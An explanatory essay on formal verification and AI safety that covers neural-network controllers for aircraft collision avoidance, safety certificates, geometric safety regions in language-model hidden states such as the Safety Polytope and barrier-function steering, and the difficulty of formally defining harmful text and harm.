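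The verifier matters because sampling can miss an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared verification with sampling on a toy problem, a car climbing a hill, with 341,523 cells. Sampling 100 random points per cell missed only one possible action, but a single omission is enough to invalidate a proof.

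For VerticalCAS, the system of climb and descend advisories, Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed when they allowed the pilot to react up to three seconds late. The network would advise a descent and then, because the aircraft was still climbing on old advice, switch to a climb just as the pilot began to descend. After they added a rule against reversing the advice a second time, the proof succeeded again. Each of these advisories can be sensible for the state in which the network gives it, so checking a property of a single run of the network could easily miss the problem.

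HorizontalCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu, was much harder to verify. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and changed the networks' inputs from distance and angle to x and y coordinates, which made the calculation more precise. The analysis still took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed or when the position measurements were off by up to 5%. Because the method overestimates what the aircraft can reach, these failures don't show that the system is unsafe.

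Bak and Tran later proved in about a minute that the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounded inputs, are safe at the same two speeds. Varying the speeds exposed the collisions. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that general closed-loop tools could not do a full analysis covering every speed and heading. They noted that rounding scales better but may not work for systems with more inputs.

### The defence of network-level properties

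There are still good reasons to check a network separately from the rest of the system. This takes less work because it needs no model of the aircraft, the pilot or the intruder, and the results hold however these behave. It also finds faults worth correcting, such as the one that property 8 exposed.

The best reply is that engineers can choose network-level properties that do supply the third claim, like those Julian and colleagues based on "safeable" regions for climb and descend advisories. On this view, checking single runs is a sound method, and the problem with the ten ACAS Xu properties is that nobody derived them from the aircraft's motion.

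This is correct, but such properties are hard to write and can be too strict. Adler and Jeannin began the same work for turns. When an aircraft turns and then flies straight, a safety buffer around it sweeps out a curved strip followed by a straight one, and any obstacle outside both is safe. Their formulas assume a stationary obstacle and a turn that ends at a known angle. ACAS Xu must handle moving aircraft, and its advisories give a turn rate but no final heading, so the formulas do not yet apply to it.

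A network-level property can be stricter than necessary because it covers every state in its region, including states that the system's earlier advice would always have prevented. A closed-loop analysis starts from the possible initial states and ignores network errors in states the aircraft never reaches. A network can therefore violate a safeable-region property and still keep the aircraft safe. An engineer who finds such a violation can either retrain the network or prove that the state never occurs.

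### Safety certificates over the whole state space

A neural safety certificate is an attempt to get closed-loop safety from an ordinary verifier query. It is a second network, V, that gives each state x a number. States where V(x) is zero or less form the claimed safe set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two things of it, where x′ is the state that follows x under the controller:

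> if V(x) ≤ 0, then x violates no safety constraint
>
> if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0

The first condition ensures that every state in the set is acceptable, and the second ensures that the system never leaves the set. Together they guarantee safety for as long as the system runs, although each query covers only one step.

For a car moving at v m/s, g metres from an obstacle, with a controller that always brakes at 5 m/s², the formula V = v²/10 − g is a valid certificate. V stays constant because braking reduces the stopping distance and the gap by the same amount. The simpler formula V = 10 − g, under which every gap of at least 10 metres counts as safe, meets the first condition but not the second, because a car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s starts in the set and leaves it a moment later.

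A certificate has to satisfy both conditions throughout the state space, because one state that leads out of the set breaks the guarantee for every state that leads to it. Yang and colleagues' cersyve benchmark therefore covers the whole state space. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each task comes with two certificates, one from initial training and one that its designers trained further.

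That further training uses the verifier's counterexamples, which are states that break a condition. Each one is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that this exchange between an imprecise learner and an exact verifier works surprisingly well on many kinds of problem. Because the verifier returns only one counterexample at a time, Yang and colleagues first run a faster search that removes many at once. They obtained verified certificates for all nine tasks.

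Training can meet both conditions by shrinking the safe set, since a smaller set makes them easier to meet and an empty set meets them automatically. Yang and colleagues found that the set sometimes shrank until it was empty. They counter this by rewarding the network for including acceptable states from which the system enters the set in one step. Anyone who reports a verified certificate should also report the size of its safe set.

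Size is the other obstacle, since verifying a fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. The method also requires equations of motion made of linear pieces, so curved dynamics have to be approximated. A certificate for ACAS Xu would have to cover more variables than any of the nine tasks, as well as the switching between 45 networks.

Two papers from 2025 relax the demand for a complete proof in advance. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* trains certificates on samples of a system's behaviour and gives statistical guarantees of how well they generalise. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* checks the certificate while the system runs. A monitor predicts the states the system could reach over a short period and verifies the certificate only for those states. This avoids searching states that the system never visits,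 and it works without access to the controller. But a check can then fail during operation, so the system needs a backup that can still bring it to safety within the look-ahead period.

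## Regions for harmful language inside a model's representations

Engineers can define a collision by distances, but there is no such measure for "do not produce harmful text". A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No point lies halfway between two such sequences, so nobody can define the set of all threats as a box of numerical ranges.

A language model, however, turns each token into a vector and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, which carries information about the text so far. A model that refuses dangerous requests but answers similar harmless ones must compute a difference between them, and that difference must appear somewhere in its hidden states. This is the best argument for defining the region over hidden states. As with stop signs, people can label examples and fit the boundary to them.

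Such a boundary could support three claims, which need different evidence:

- It correctly sorts new examples that resemble the training data.
- It also works for kinds of harm and for languages that the training data lacks.
- Somebody has proved something about the text that the model produces.

### Boxes around a sentence and its rewordings

A sentence encoder is a network trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) built verification problems from such vectors in *NLP Verification*, and their method produced the competition's safeNLP benchmark.

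One of their two datasets contains 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. New laws may require a chatbot to answer such questions truthfully. The other contains 2,917 medical and non-medical questions. A small classifier has to recognise the sensitive questions so that a more tightly controlled system can answer them. Neither dataset consists of harmful text. The researchers found only one earlier paper on verification for language that used safety-critical data, which was a collection of toxic comments.

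They construct each input region in four steps:

1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate rewordings, either with rules that add typos and rearrange words or by asking a language model to rephrase the sentence.
3. Turn the sentence and its rewordings into vectors of 30 numbers.
4. Enclose these vectors in the smallest box, after rotating the axes so that boxes fit the data more tightly.

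The classifier must give every point in the box the same label. With two classes, the unsafe output region is a single half-space. The classifier has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the proof starts from the 30 numbers representing each sentence, so it does not cover the encoder. Which sentences fall inside the box matters most.

The table compares these boxes with simpler regions. The "rewordings inside" are new rewordings of training sentences. All proofs use the same basic classifiers and the same verifier, ERAN.

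| Region | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Robot questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cubes of radius 0.005 around each sentence | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 around each sentence | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around each sentence's rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
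| One box around the whole class | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |

A verifier can prove the safety requirement on most of the smallest cubes, but these contain almost no sentences beyond those at their centres. It can't prove the requirement on the largest box, which contains the most rewordings. Boxes around rewordings are a better compromise. For medical questions, they contain hardly more rewordings than the larger cubes, but the verifier can prove the requirement on ten times as many of these boxes. With a more exact verifier and a classifier trained on such boxes, the verified share of boxes rose to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones.

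The 47.67% figure counts every box, including the many that the verifier could not prove. The new rewordings come from sentences that already have a box, so they don't show what happens to a question that nobody had collected.

In a later experiment, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of the rewordings of medical questions. The researchers appear to have built the boxes from these same rewordings. The verifier had proved 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical boxes, and the percentages would be this close if each box simply contained its own rewordings.

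The boxes rarely contained sentences with the wrong meaning. In the worst case, three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained a sentence from the other class, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. The count seems to include only the 744 or so proved boxes, which would make the rate among those about 0.4% rather than the reported 0.09%. One of the misplaced sentences was a rewording of "Are you a chump?", which differs from "Are you a robot?" by a single word. These results are good evidence that sentences with nearby vectors usually have similar meanings, at least for two narrow topics.

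The test for intruders does not detect mislabelled rewordings that are used to build the box. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. Two annotators each judged 50 machine-written rewordings from the robot dataset and rejected the label for 20% and 24% of them. If a mislabelled rewording helps define a box, the verifier proves that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding rewordings whose vectors point in a very different direction from the original's, but this filter relies on the same encoder whose accuracy is in question.

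### The Safety Polytope

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) defines the region in the language model's own hidden states, so that its method, the Safety Polytope, can intervene while the model generates text.

The approach starts from the constrained Markov decision process, in which a series of decisions should earn as much reward as possible while keeping certain costs within set limits. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the decision is the next token. The reward measures how good the text is, and each cost measures one kind of harm. A policy, or way of choosing tokens, is safe if the expected total of each cost stays within its limit.

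If each expected cost is a linear function of the average features of the text a policy produces, then any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, if the budget is 10 and two policies have expected costs of 4 and 8, using each half of the time gives an expected cost of 6. A few safe policies therefore define a convex region of safe policies with flat sides. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work on learning constraints from demonstrations.

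The result is about averages over whole texts, so it applies to single hidden states only by analogy and doesn't imply that the point halfway between two safe hidden states is safe. It also uses only safe demonstrations, which makes the region cautious, whereas a boundary fitted between safe and unsafe examples can wrongly include unsafe states or exclude safe ones.

The other motivation is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. If "violent" has such a direction, a limit on how far a hidden state may go in that direction confines it to a half-space, and several such limits together confine it to a polytope.

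The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on texts that people or automatic classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state at the last token in one chosen layer.
2. Pass this vector through a "concept encoder", a trained layer of weighted sums and ReLUs, to get a feature vector f.
3. Fit K half-spaces φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ. Training penalises a safe example for every inequality it breaks or nearly breaks. It penalises an unsafe example unless the example clearly breaks the one inequality assigned to it.
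4. While the model writes, check the inequalities before each new token. If one fails, find the nearest hidden state that satisfies them all, put it in place of the original and let the remaining layers choose the token.

For example, suppose two features have the limits f₁ ≤ 3 and f₂ ≤ 2. The vector (4, 1) breaks the first limit, and the smallest correction moves it to (3, 1). Chen and colleagues search over hidden states with up to 4,096 numbers and run only a few steps of an approximate optimisation, so the corrected state can still be slightly outside the polytope.

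The polytope here is the safe region, so the unsafe region is a union of K half-spaces. The safe region is a polytope only in feature space. The corresponding set of hidden states has flat sides but need not be convex, because the encoder uses ReLUs.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models with prompts designed to get harmful answers. For each model, they trained the polytope on the three most effective types of prompt and tested it on those three and six new types. The last two columns compare how well the polytope and an ordinary neural network of the same size classify test examples.

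| Model | Attacks that succeed without the polytope | With the polytope | Polytope's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.24% | 97.28% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.82% | 92.90% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 83.96% | 87.56% |

The polytope hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. Some attacks still succeeded on all three models, so the polytope does not stop a determined attacker.

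The ordinary network classifies more accurately but was less effective for steering. This supports the view that the region's shape matters. It also means that a boundary's accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to how well it will work for steering, because steering moves hidden states to places where there are no examples.

When Ministral-8B was under attack, the corrected states often led to incoherent text. Incoherent answers probably count as successful defences, so the fall from 55.77% to 3.25% would overstate how often the model refuses sensibly.

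The best evidence that harm has a geometric structure in a model's representations is that some half-spaces specialise in particular kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues trained a polytope using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then compared its half-spaces with the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 labelled examples. One half-space responded mostly to kidnapping and another to bullying. Without the concept encoder, this specialisation was much weaker, and a single half-space could be strongly associated with eight categories.

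### How many planes harm needs

A single direction captures much of the difference between harmful and safe language, but using more directions improves classification. For Ministral-8B, one half-space, which corresponds to a single direction, classified the BeaverTails categories with an average accuracy of 76.8%, and 40 half-spaces raised this to 82.5%. In the defence tests, improvement stopped at 20 to 30 half-spaces, and many were hardly ever used.

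In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) argue that far fewer are needed. They fit a separate region for each harm category and replace the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a list of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They cluster the unsafe examples in this feature space and start with one plane per cluster.

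On the instruction-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure selected two planes for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The table has no result for the remaining category. Accuracy on test examples was between 95% and 99%. On the base version, the number of planes was similar, but accuracy fell as low as 81%.

Uehara and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The choice of two clusters is weaker evidence than it looks, though. They chose the number with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest. This score needs at least two clusters, so two was the smallest possible choice, and the result doesn't show that one plane would have been worse.

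Two planes are not always enough either. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two planes classified child abuse examples with 83.3% accuracy, while five planes with random starting directions reached 93.1%. The boundaries are also linear only in the autoencoder's features. The encoder uses ReLUs to compute these features from the hidden state, and the researchers continue to train it together with the planes, so a flat boundary in the features can be bent in the original space.

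Other evidence counts against a single direction for harm. The half-spaces of the Safety Polytope specialise in different kinds of harm, which would not be expected if all harm lay along one direction. Uehara and colleagues also cite findings that models represent a set of categories as the corners of a simplex (a triangle generalised to more dimensions) and represent concepts at different levels of a hierarchy in separate subspaces. The results best fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which many kinds of harm each have a roughly flat boundary once a suitable encoder has processed the hidden state.

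### When a cone fits better than a plane

Unsafe examples may cluster around one direction rather than fill all the space on one side of a plane, so Uehara and colleagues try cones. A cone contains every point whose direction from the tip is within a fixed angle of the axis. At 90 degrees the cone becomes a half-space, so the method can learn whichever shape fits better.

For example, the unsafe region could be a cone with its tip at the origin, containing every point within 50 degrees of the positive first axis. The point (1, 1) is 45 degrees from the axis, so it is unsafe. The point (1, 2) is about 63 degrees from the axis, so it is safe. If the unsafe region were instead the half-space where the first coordinate is positive, both points would be unsafe.

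The cone helped most with child abuse, where accuracy rose from 95.7% to 97.4% on the instruction-trained Qwen3.5-9B and the learned angle was about 50 degrees. Across the 12 categories for which the paper gives comparable figures, the cone was better in five, worse in five and equal in two. The difference was at most half a percentage point in every category except child abuse.

Uehara and colleagues suggest that cones work better for categories whose unsafe examples are more tightly bunched. The correlation was 0.57 on the base model and 0.24 on the instruction-trained one, and the lower figure could easily be due to chance. When they trained one region for all categories, the cones reached 95.6% and the planes 94.0%. They attribute this gap to the software rescaling the cones' direction vectors to equal length but not the planes'. Cylinders did worse than planes on the smaller model, and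 in the combined region 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero.

Cones therefore seem to be a minor refinement. Flat boundaries already classify these examples well, and the remaining errors probably come more from the labels, the features or the model than from the boundary's shape.

### New kinds of harm and other languages

The accuracies of 95% to 99% support the claim that a simple boundary can sort new examples that resemble its training data. The test and training examples come from the same dataset, with the same categories and labelling rules. Uehara and colleagues used only English text and left other languages, unfamiliar kinds of harm and attacks to future work.

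They compared several safeguards for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts, and the results show how much can change with a different set of prompts.

| Safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed | Time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, except the model's own refusals | 82.4% | 96.5% | – |
| Polytope | 84.1% | 89.3% | 0.18 ms |
| A separate language model that checks the answer | 83.0% | 95.5% | 59.5 ms |

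The polytope blocked 1.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 7.2 points more of the helpful ones. This is a poor tradeoff for most uses, although the check is about 330 times as fast as the separate model. The model already refused most of the harmful prompts, so the polytope could improve only on the difficult ones that were left.

Chen and colleagues' results go a little further, because the polytope reduced the success of attack types that were not in its training data. These attacks were new ways of asking for harmful text, though, which is a smaller change from the training data than a new kind of harm would be.

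These regions may miss new kinds of harmful text. A state counts as safe unless it breaks one of the inequalities, and training places those inequalities where they separate the known unsafe examples from the safe ones. A new kind of harmful text can lie in a direction that no inequality limits. A region drawn tightly around safe examples would treat unfamiliar text as unsafe by default, but would also block a lot of harmless text on unfamiliar subjects.

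Researchers could use their existing data to test whether the region contains harmful language it was not fitted to. They could leave out one of the 14 categories, fit the region to the other 13 and count how many examples of the missing category it contains. To test another language, they could translate the same examples. The region would contain the translations only if their hidden states in the chosen layer were similar to those of the original sentences.

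### Barrier functions for text generation

Control theory offers a way to turn a boundary into a rule for steering. Like a safety certificate, a barrier function b gives each state a number, here positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If h is the hidden state and u is the change in it, the rule is:

> ∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which b changes, so under this rule b can fall by at most a fraction α of its current value in one step. For example, if α = 0.5 and b = 2, b can fall by at most 1. The permitted fall shrinks towards zero as the state approaches the edge.

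Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language models in *BarrierSteer*. They object that the Safety Polytope allows only linear boundaries, takes a long time to correct each state and may need retraining when somebody adds a constraint. Their barrier functions are neural networks, so the boundary can curve. For each token, they choose the change u that satisfies the rule and is closest to the change the model would have made by itself. A formula gives u directly, which makes steering 58 to 79 times as fast as with the Safety Polytope. They report far fewer successful attacks across four model families.

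In a continuously moving system, a state that starts inside the region and always obeys the rule stays inside. A language model's state jumps once per token. The rule uses the slope of b at a single point, so a long jump near a curved boundary can end outside the region even if it satisfies the rule.

The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. People or classifiers label whole answers, and Tran and colleagues then label every token in an unsafe answer "unsafe". If an unsafe answer begins with a harmless introduction, that introduction is mislabeled in the training data. Their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property, which no theorem about barrier functions can establish.

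### What the proofs are about

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proof about generation. It builds on earlier work that used barrier functions to keep a toxicity score below a threshold. That method lets the score come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error could push it over. The 2026 paper's filter keeps a minimum distance between the score and the threshold by adjusting the vector of the first token.

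The distance between the score and the threshold provably never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is smaller. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the target distance is 0.2 and the score starts at 0.35, the distance starts at 0.15. The score then never rises above 0.35, and the filter moves it down towards 0.3.

The mathematics requires a smooth toxicity classifier, which excludes networks built with ReLUs. An engineer can instead use a smooth approximation of the classifier and subtract the approximation error from the margin. If the approximation's score is always within 0.03 of the original's, and the filter keeps the approximation's score at least 0.1 below a threshold of 0.5, the original's score is at most 0.43.

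The theorem applies to an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its layers merge into a continuous flow, and the filter can change the first token's vector without limit. It also leaves out the rounding of numbers, the random choice of tokens and the restriction that each token can depend only on earlier ones. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and its toxicity score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model. They tested the filter in simulations of a small transformer.

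Even without any of these simplifications, the theorem would still be about the classifier's score, so a dangerous text that scores low would satisfy it.

The safeNLP proofs show that real but small classifiers give the same label to every vector in a box. A whole large language model cannot yet be verified this way. Casadio and colleagues report that the strongest verifiers handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. They suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of the language model to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed rules.

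That arrangement can guarantee what happens to any question whose vector lies in a proved box, but the vector for a new question about medicine may fall outside every proved box. The arrangement also doesn't limit what the language model writes in reply to the questions it still receives. A proof about the replies would have to show that no text the model can produce is harmful, using a definition of harmful text that doesn't come from another classifier.

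## The case that harm cannot be written as a region, and the alternatives

Sceptics doubt that anyone can define harmful text without relying on a classifier, though a set of harmful answers may well exist for a fixed situation. Suppose you fix the question, the person asking and everything else about the world, and limit answers to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are then about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, and any judge who labels each one harmful or not harmful divides them into two sets.

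The objection is that such a set is useless as a specification. Nobody can describe it briefly enough for a person to check, people disagree about what belongs in it, and the only way to find out whether an answer belongs is to ask the judge. The near mid-air collision cylinder has none of these problems. Two numbers define it, the researchers who use it accept those numbers by convention, and anyone who knows the aircraft's positions can tell whether one aircraft is inside the other's cylinder.

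Supporters of formal guarantees concede much of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in critical uses should come with mathematical safety guarantees. One of its examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people dispute borderline cases because "harm" is vague. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

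### The same text in different settings

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of "once a year", which is a good answer to someone who asks how often a tax report is due but terrible advice to someone who asks how often to shower. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, similarly points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

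This rules out a single fixed set of harmful answers, but the outputs a specification forbids can depend on the input. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, forbid "clear of conflict" only in certain encounters. If U(x) is the set of answers that would be harmful in reply to x, the requirement is that f(x) is never in U(x). Writing U(x) for every possible question would be far more work than writing one set, but in principle a specification can account for any context included in the model's input.

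Context that never reaches the model is a much more serious problem. Suppose a nurse and a would-be poisoner type the same question about the lethal dose of a drug. The model receives identical tokens, so no rule about inputs and outputs can allow the answer in one case and forbid it in the other. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between refusing the nurse and answering the poisoner. A hospital could check its staff's credentials and pass them to the model as an extra input, but this only works for facts that somebody can check, and intentions can rarely be checked.

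### Consequences that come later

Harm often depends on what people do with an answer. Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's replies can't be used for misinformation. The recipient might post a reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers wouldn't even know whose minds they had to model.

In biology, the problem is scale. According to Dickson, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

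A reader replying to Dickson's essay rightly objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People can list known dangerous sequences, and a machine can check an order against the list without simulating anybody. But the requirement is then "not on the list" rather than "harmless", so a new pathogen would pass.

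These cases are hard because the harm is delayed and nobody has equations that predict how readers of a text will behave. A collision also happens some time after the bad advice that caused it, but engineers can calculate backwards from the collision with equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without saying how likely each one is, and proving safety for all of them.

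Engineers take the same cautious approach to an intruder aircraft. But an aircraft can only turn and climb so fast, which keeps the set of behaviours small. A person who reads an answer about chemistry could do almost anything with it. If the model includes every behaviour, the specification forbids nearly every useful answer, because nearly every one leads to harm in some case. The modellers can leave out unlikely behaviours, but then the proof doesn't cover them.

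### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Suppose a bank's automated assistant may transfer at most £1,000 at a time, and a verifier proves that it never exceeds this limit. Fifty transfers can still move £50,000, even though each output meets the specification. The climb and descend advisories had a similar weakness.

For the bank the remedy is simple. Engineers add the total transferred so far today, s, as an input and require the next transfer a to satisfy

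> s + a ≤ 5,000

This is a half-space, and any auditor can understand it. Harm that comes from a combination of outputs can therefore sometimes be written as a region.

Keeping a running total is much harder for text. Someone who wants to build a weapon can ask a dozen questions that a chemistry student might also ask. One answer can be useless until another supplies the missing step, so knowledge can't be added up the way pounds can. The person can also spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, so no system has the whole history. A rule against every answer that could contribute to a weapon would forbid a lot of ordinary chemistry.

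### Specifying outcomes instead of outputs

Engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Seshia and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to systems with learned components. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise their argument as saying that engineers can sometimes formalise safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot formalise correct behaviour for its object detector. Seshia and colleagues also propose ways to automatically divide a system into components and infer what each must guarantee to the others. Dickson cites the same group for the opposite lesson, that many layers of uncertainty separate such models from the physical world.

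A specification for the whole system makes good sense for a language model that operates machinery or moves money. If the model only talks to people, the whole system includes those people.

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise the approach to AI systems of any kind. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of each output
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in the terms of that model
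- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

The unsafe region is now a set of states of the world, as it was for aircraft. The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably stays safe for n steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least

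> (1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9%, but a rate of one in a thousand gives only 37%. A model of human behaviour that failed once in a thousand steps would be remarkable, but still too inaccurate for this purpose.

Measuring ε is also difficult. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that people can analyse formally. It cites early results, including models whose simplification error researchers can measure, but presents its overall proposal as a vision for the next generation of systems.

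Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

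Making assumptions explicit is a good reason to write down a world model, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one accurate enough for a guarantee. The argument from dangerous AI is even weaker, because an AI might predict people well in a form that nobody can inspect, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that people can understand and audit.

The specification itself may also reintroduce the judge. Dalrymple and colleagues allow formulas in which neural networks define human concepts, as the stop-sign detector did for "slow down at a stop sign". A formula that forbids "injury" is then only as good as the network that recognises injuries. They also warn about simpler substitutes for harm that are easier to measure. A substitute can match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

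### What the British programme had delivered by 2026

Dalrymple began applying these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that now aims to let teams of AI agents model and verify critical systems.

The original plan was more ambitious. Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme set out to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

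Faster AI progress changed that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities, and the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. The programme moved £18 million from this work to its mathematical tools. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

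By mid-2026, the tools were still being built. ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work, but it names no deployed system with a safety guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure.

ARIA says it chose cybersecurity for its urgency and faster feedback. The choice also avoids much of the specification problem. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and engineers can write down which connections a firewall should allow. A successful demonstration would be useful but only weak evidence that anyone can specify what counts as harmful advice.

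### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Ammann mentions one possible form of specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This still needs a definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer one. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than some default level.
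- The act, rather than an available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation checks whether changing the act changes the outcome, but it may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. This is meant to handle a well-known puzzle in which a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack he would have died anyway, so by a plain comparison the heart attack did him no harm. If the test holds fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as harm, as most people expect.

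The same researchers measure the amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If d is the default and u is the value of an outcome to the person, then

> harm = (the smaller of d and u(better outcome)) − u(actual outcome)

or zero if that is negative. When several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts.

Suppose, for example, that a patient can take a medicine or have an operation. The medicine keeps the patient stable, with a value of 0.5. The operation has a 99% chance of restoring full health, with a value of 1, and a 1% chance of causing death, with a value of 0. The table applies the formula and averages over the operation's possible results.

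| Default | Expected harm of the medicine | Expected harm of the operation | Less harmful choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full health (1) | 0.495 | 0.005 | Operation |
| Stable on the medicine (0.5) | 0 | 0.005 | Medicine |

Both rows have the same medical facts but different defaults. For the first row, the paper's reasoning gives harms of 0.5 and 0.01 because it measures both from the default, but the choice is the same. Beckers and colleagues consider a default of full health reasonable for a patient who rejects any lasting illness, and a default of 0.5 reasonable for one who has got used to the medicine.

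They give no general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, because waiters there expect tips and depend on them, but does no harm in a country where nobody expects a tip. On this view, two people who disagree about harm can at least identify the default value they disagree about.

They may also disagree about which alternatives to compare. In another example, a driverless car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, and its passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury. The manufacturer can defend the choice because it gave the car only two options, the fence or a worse crash. Bob says the car should have warned him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. Whether a better option existed then depends on how well Bob drives.

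Researchers who agree that harm is causal still calculate it differently. Beckers and colleagues compare their figures with those in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) for two treatments of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
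| Patients harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

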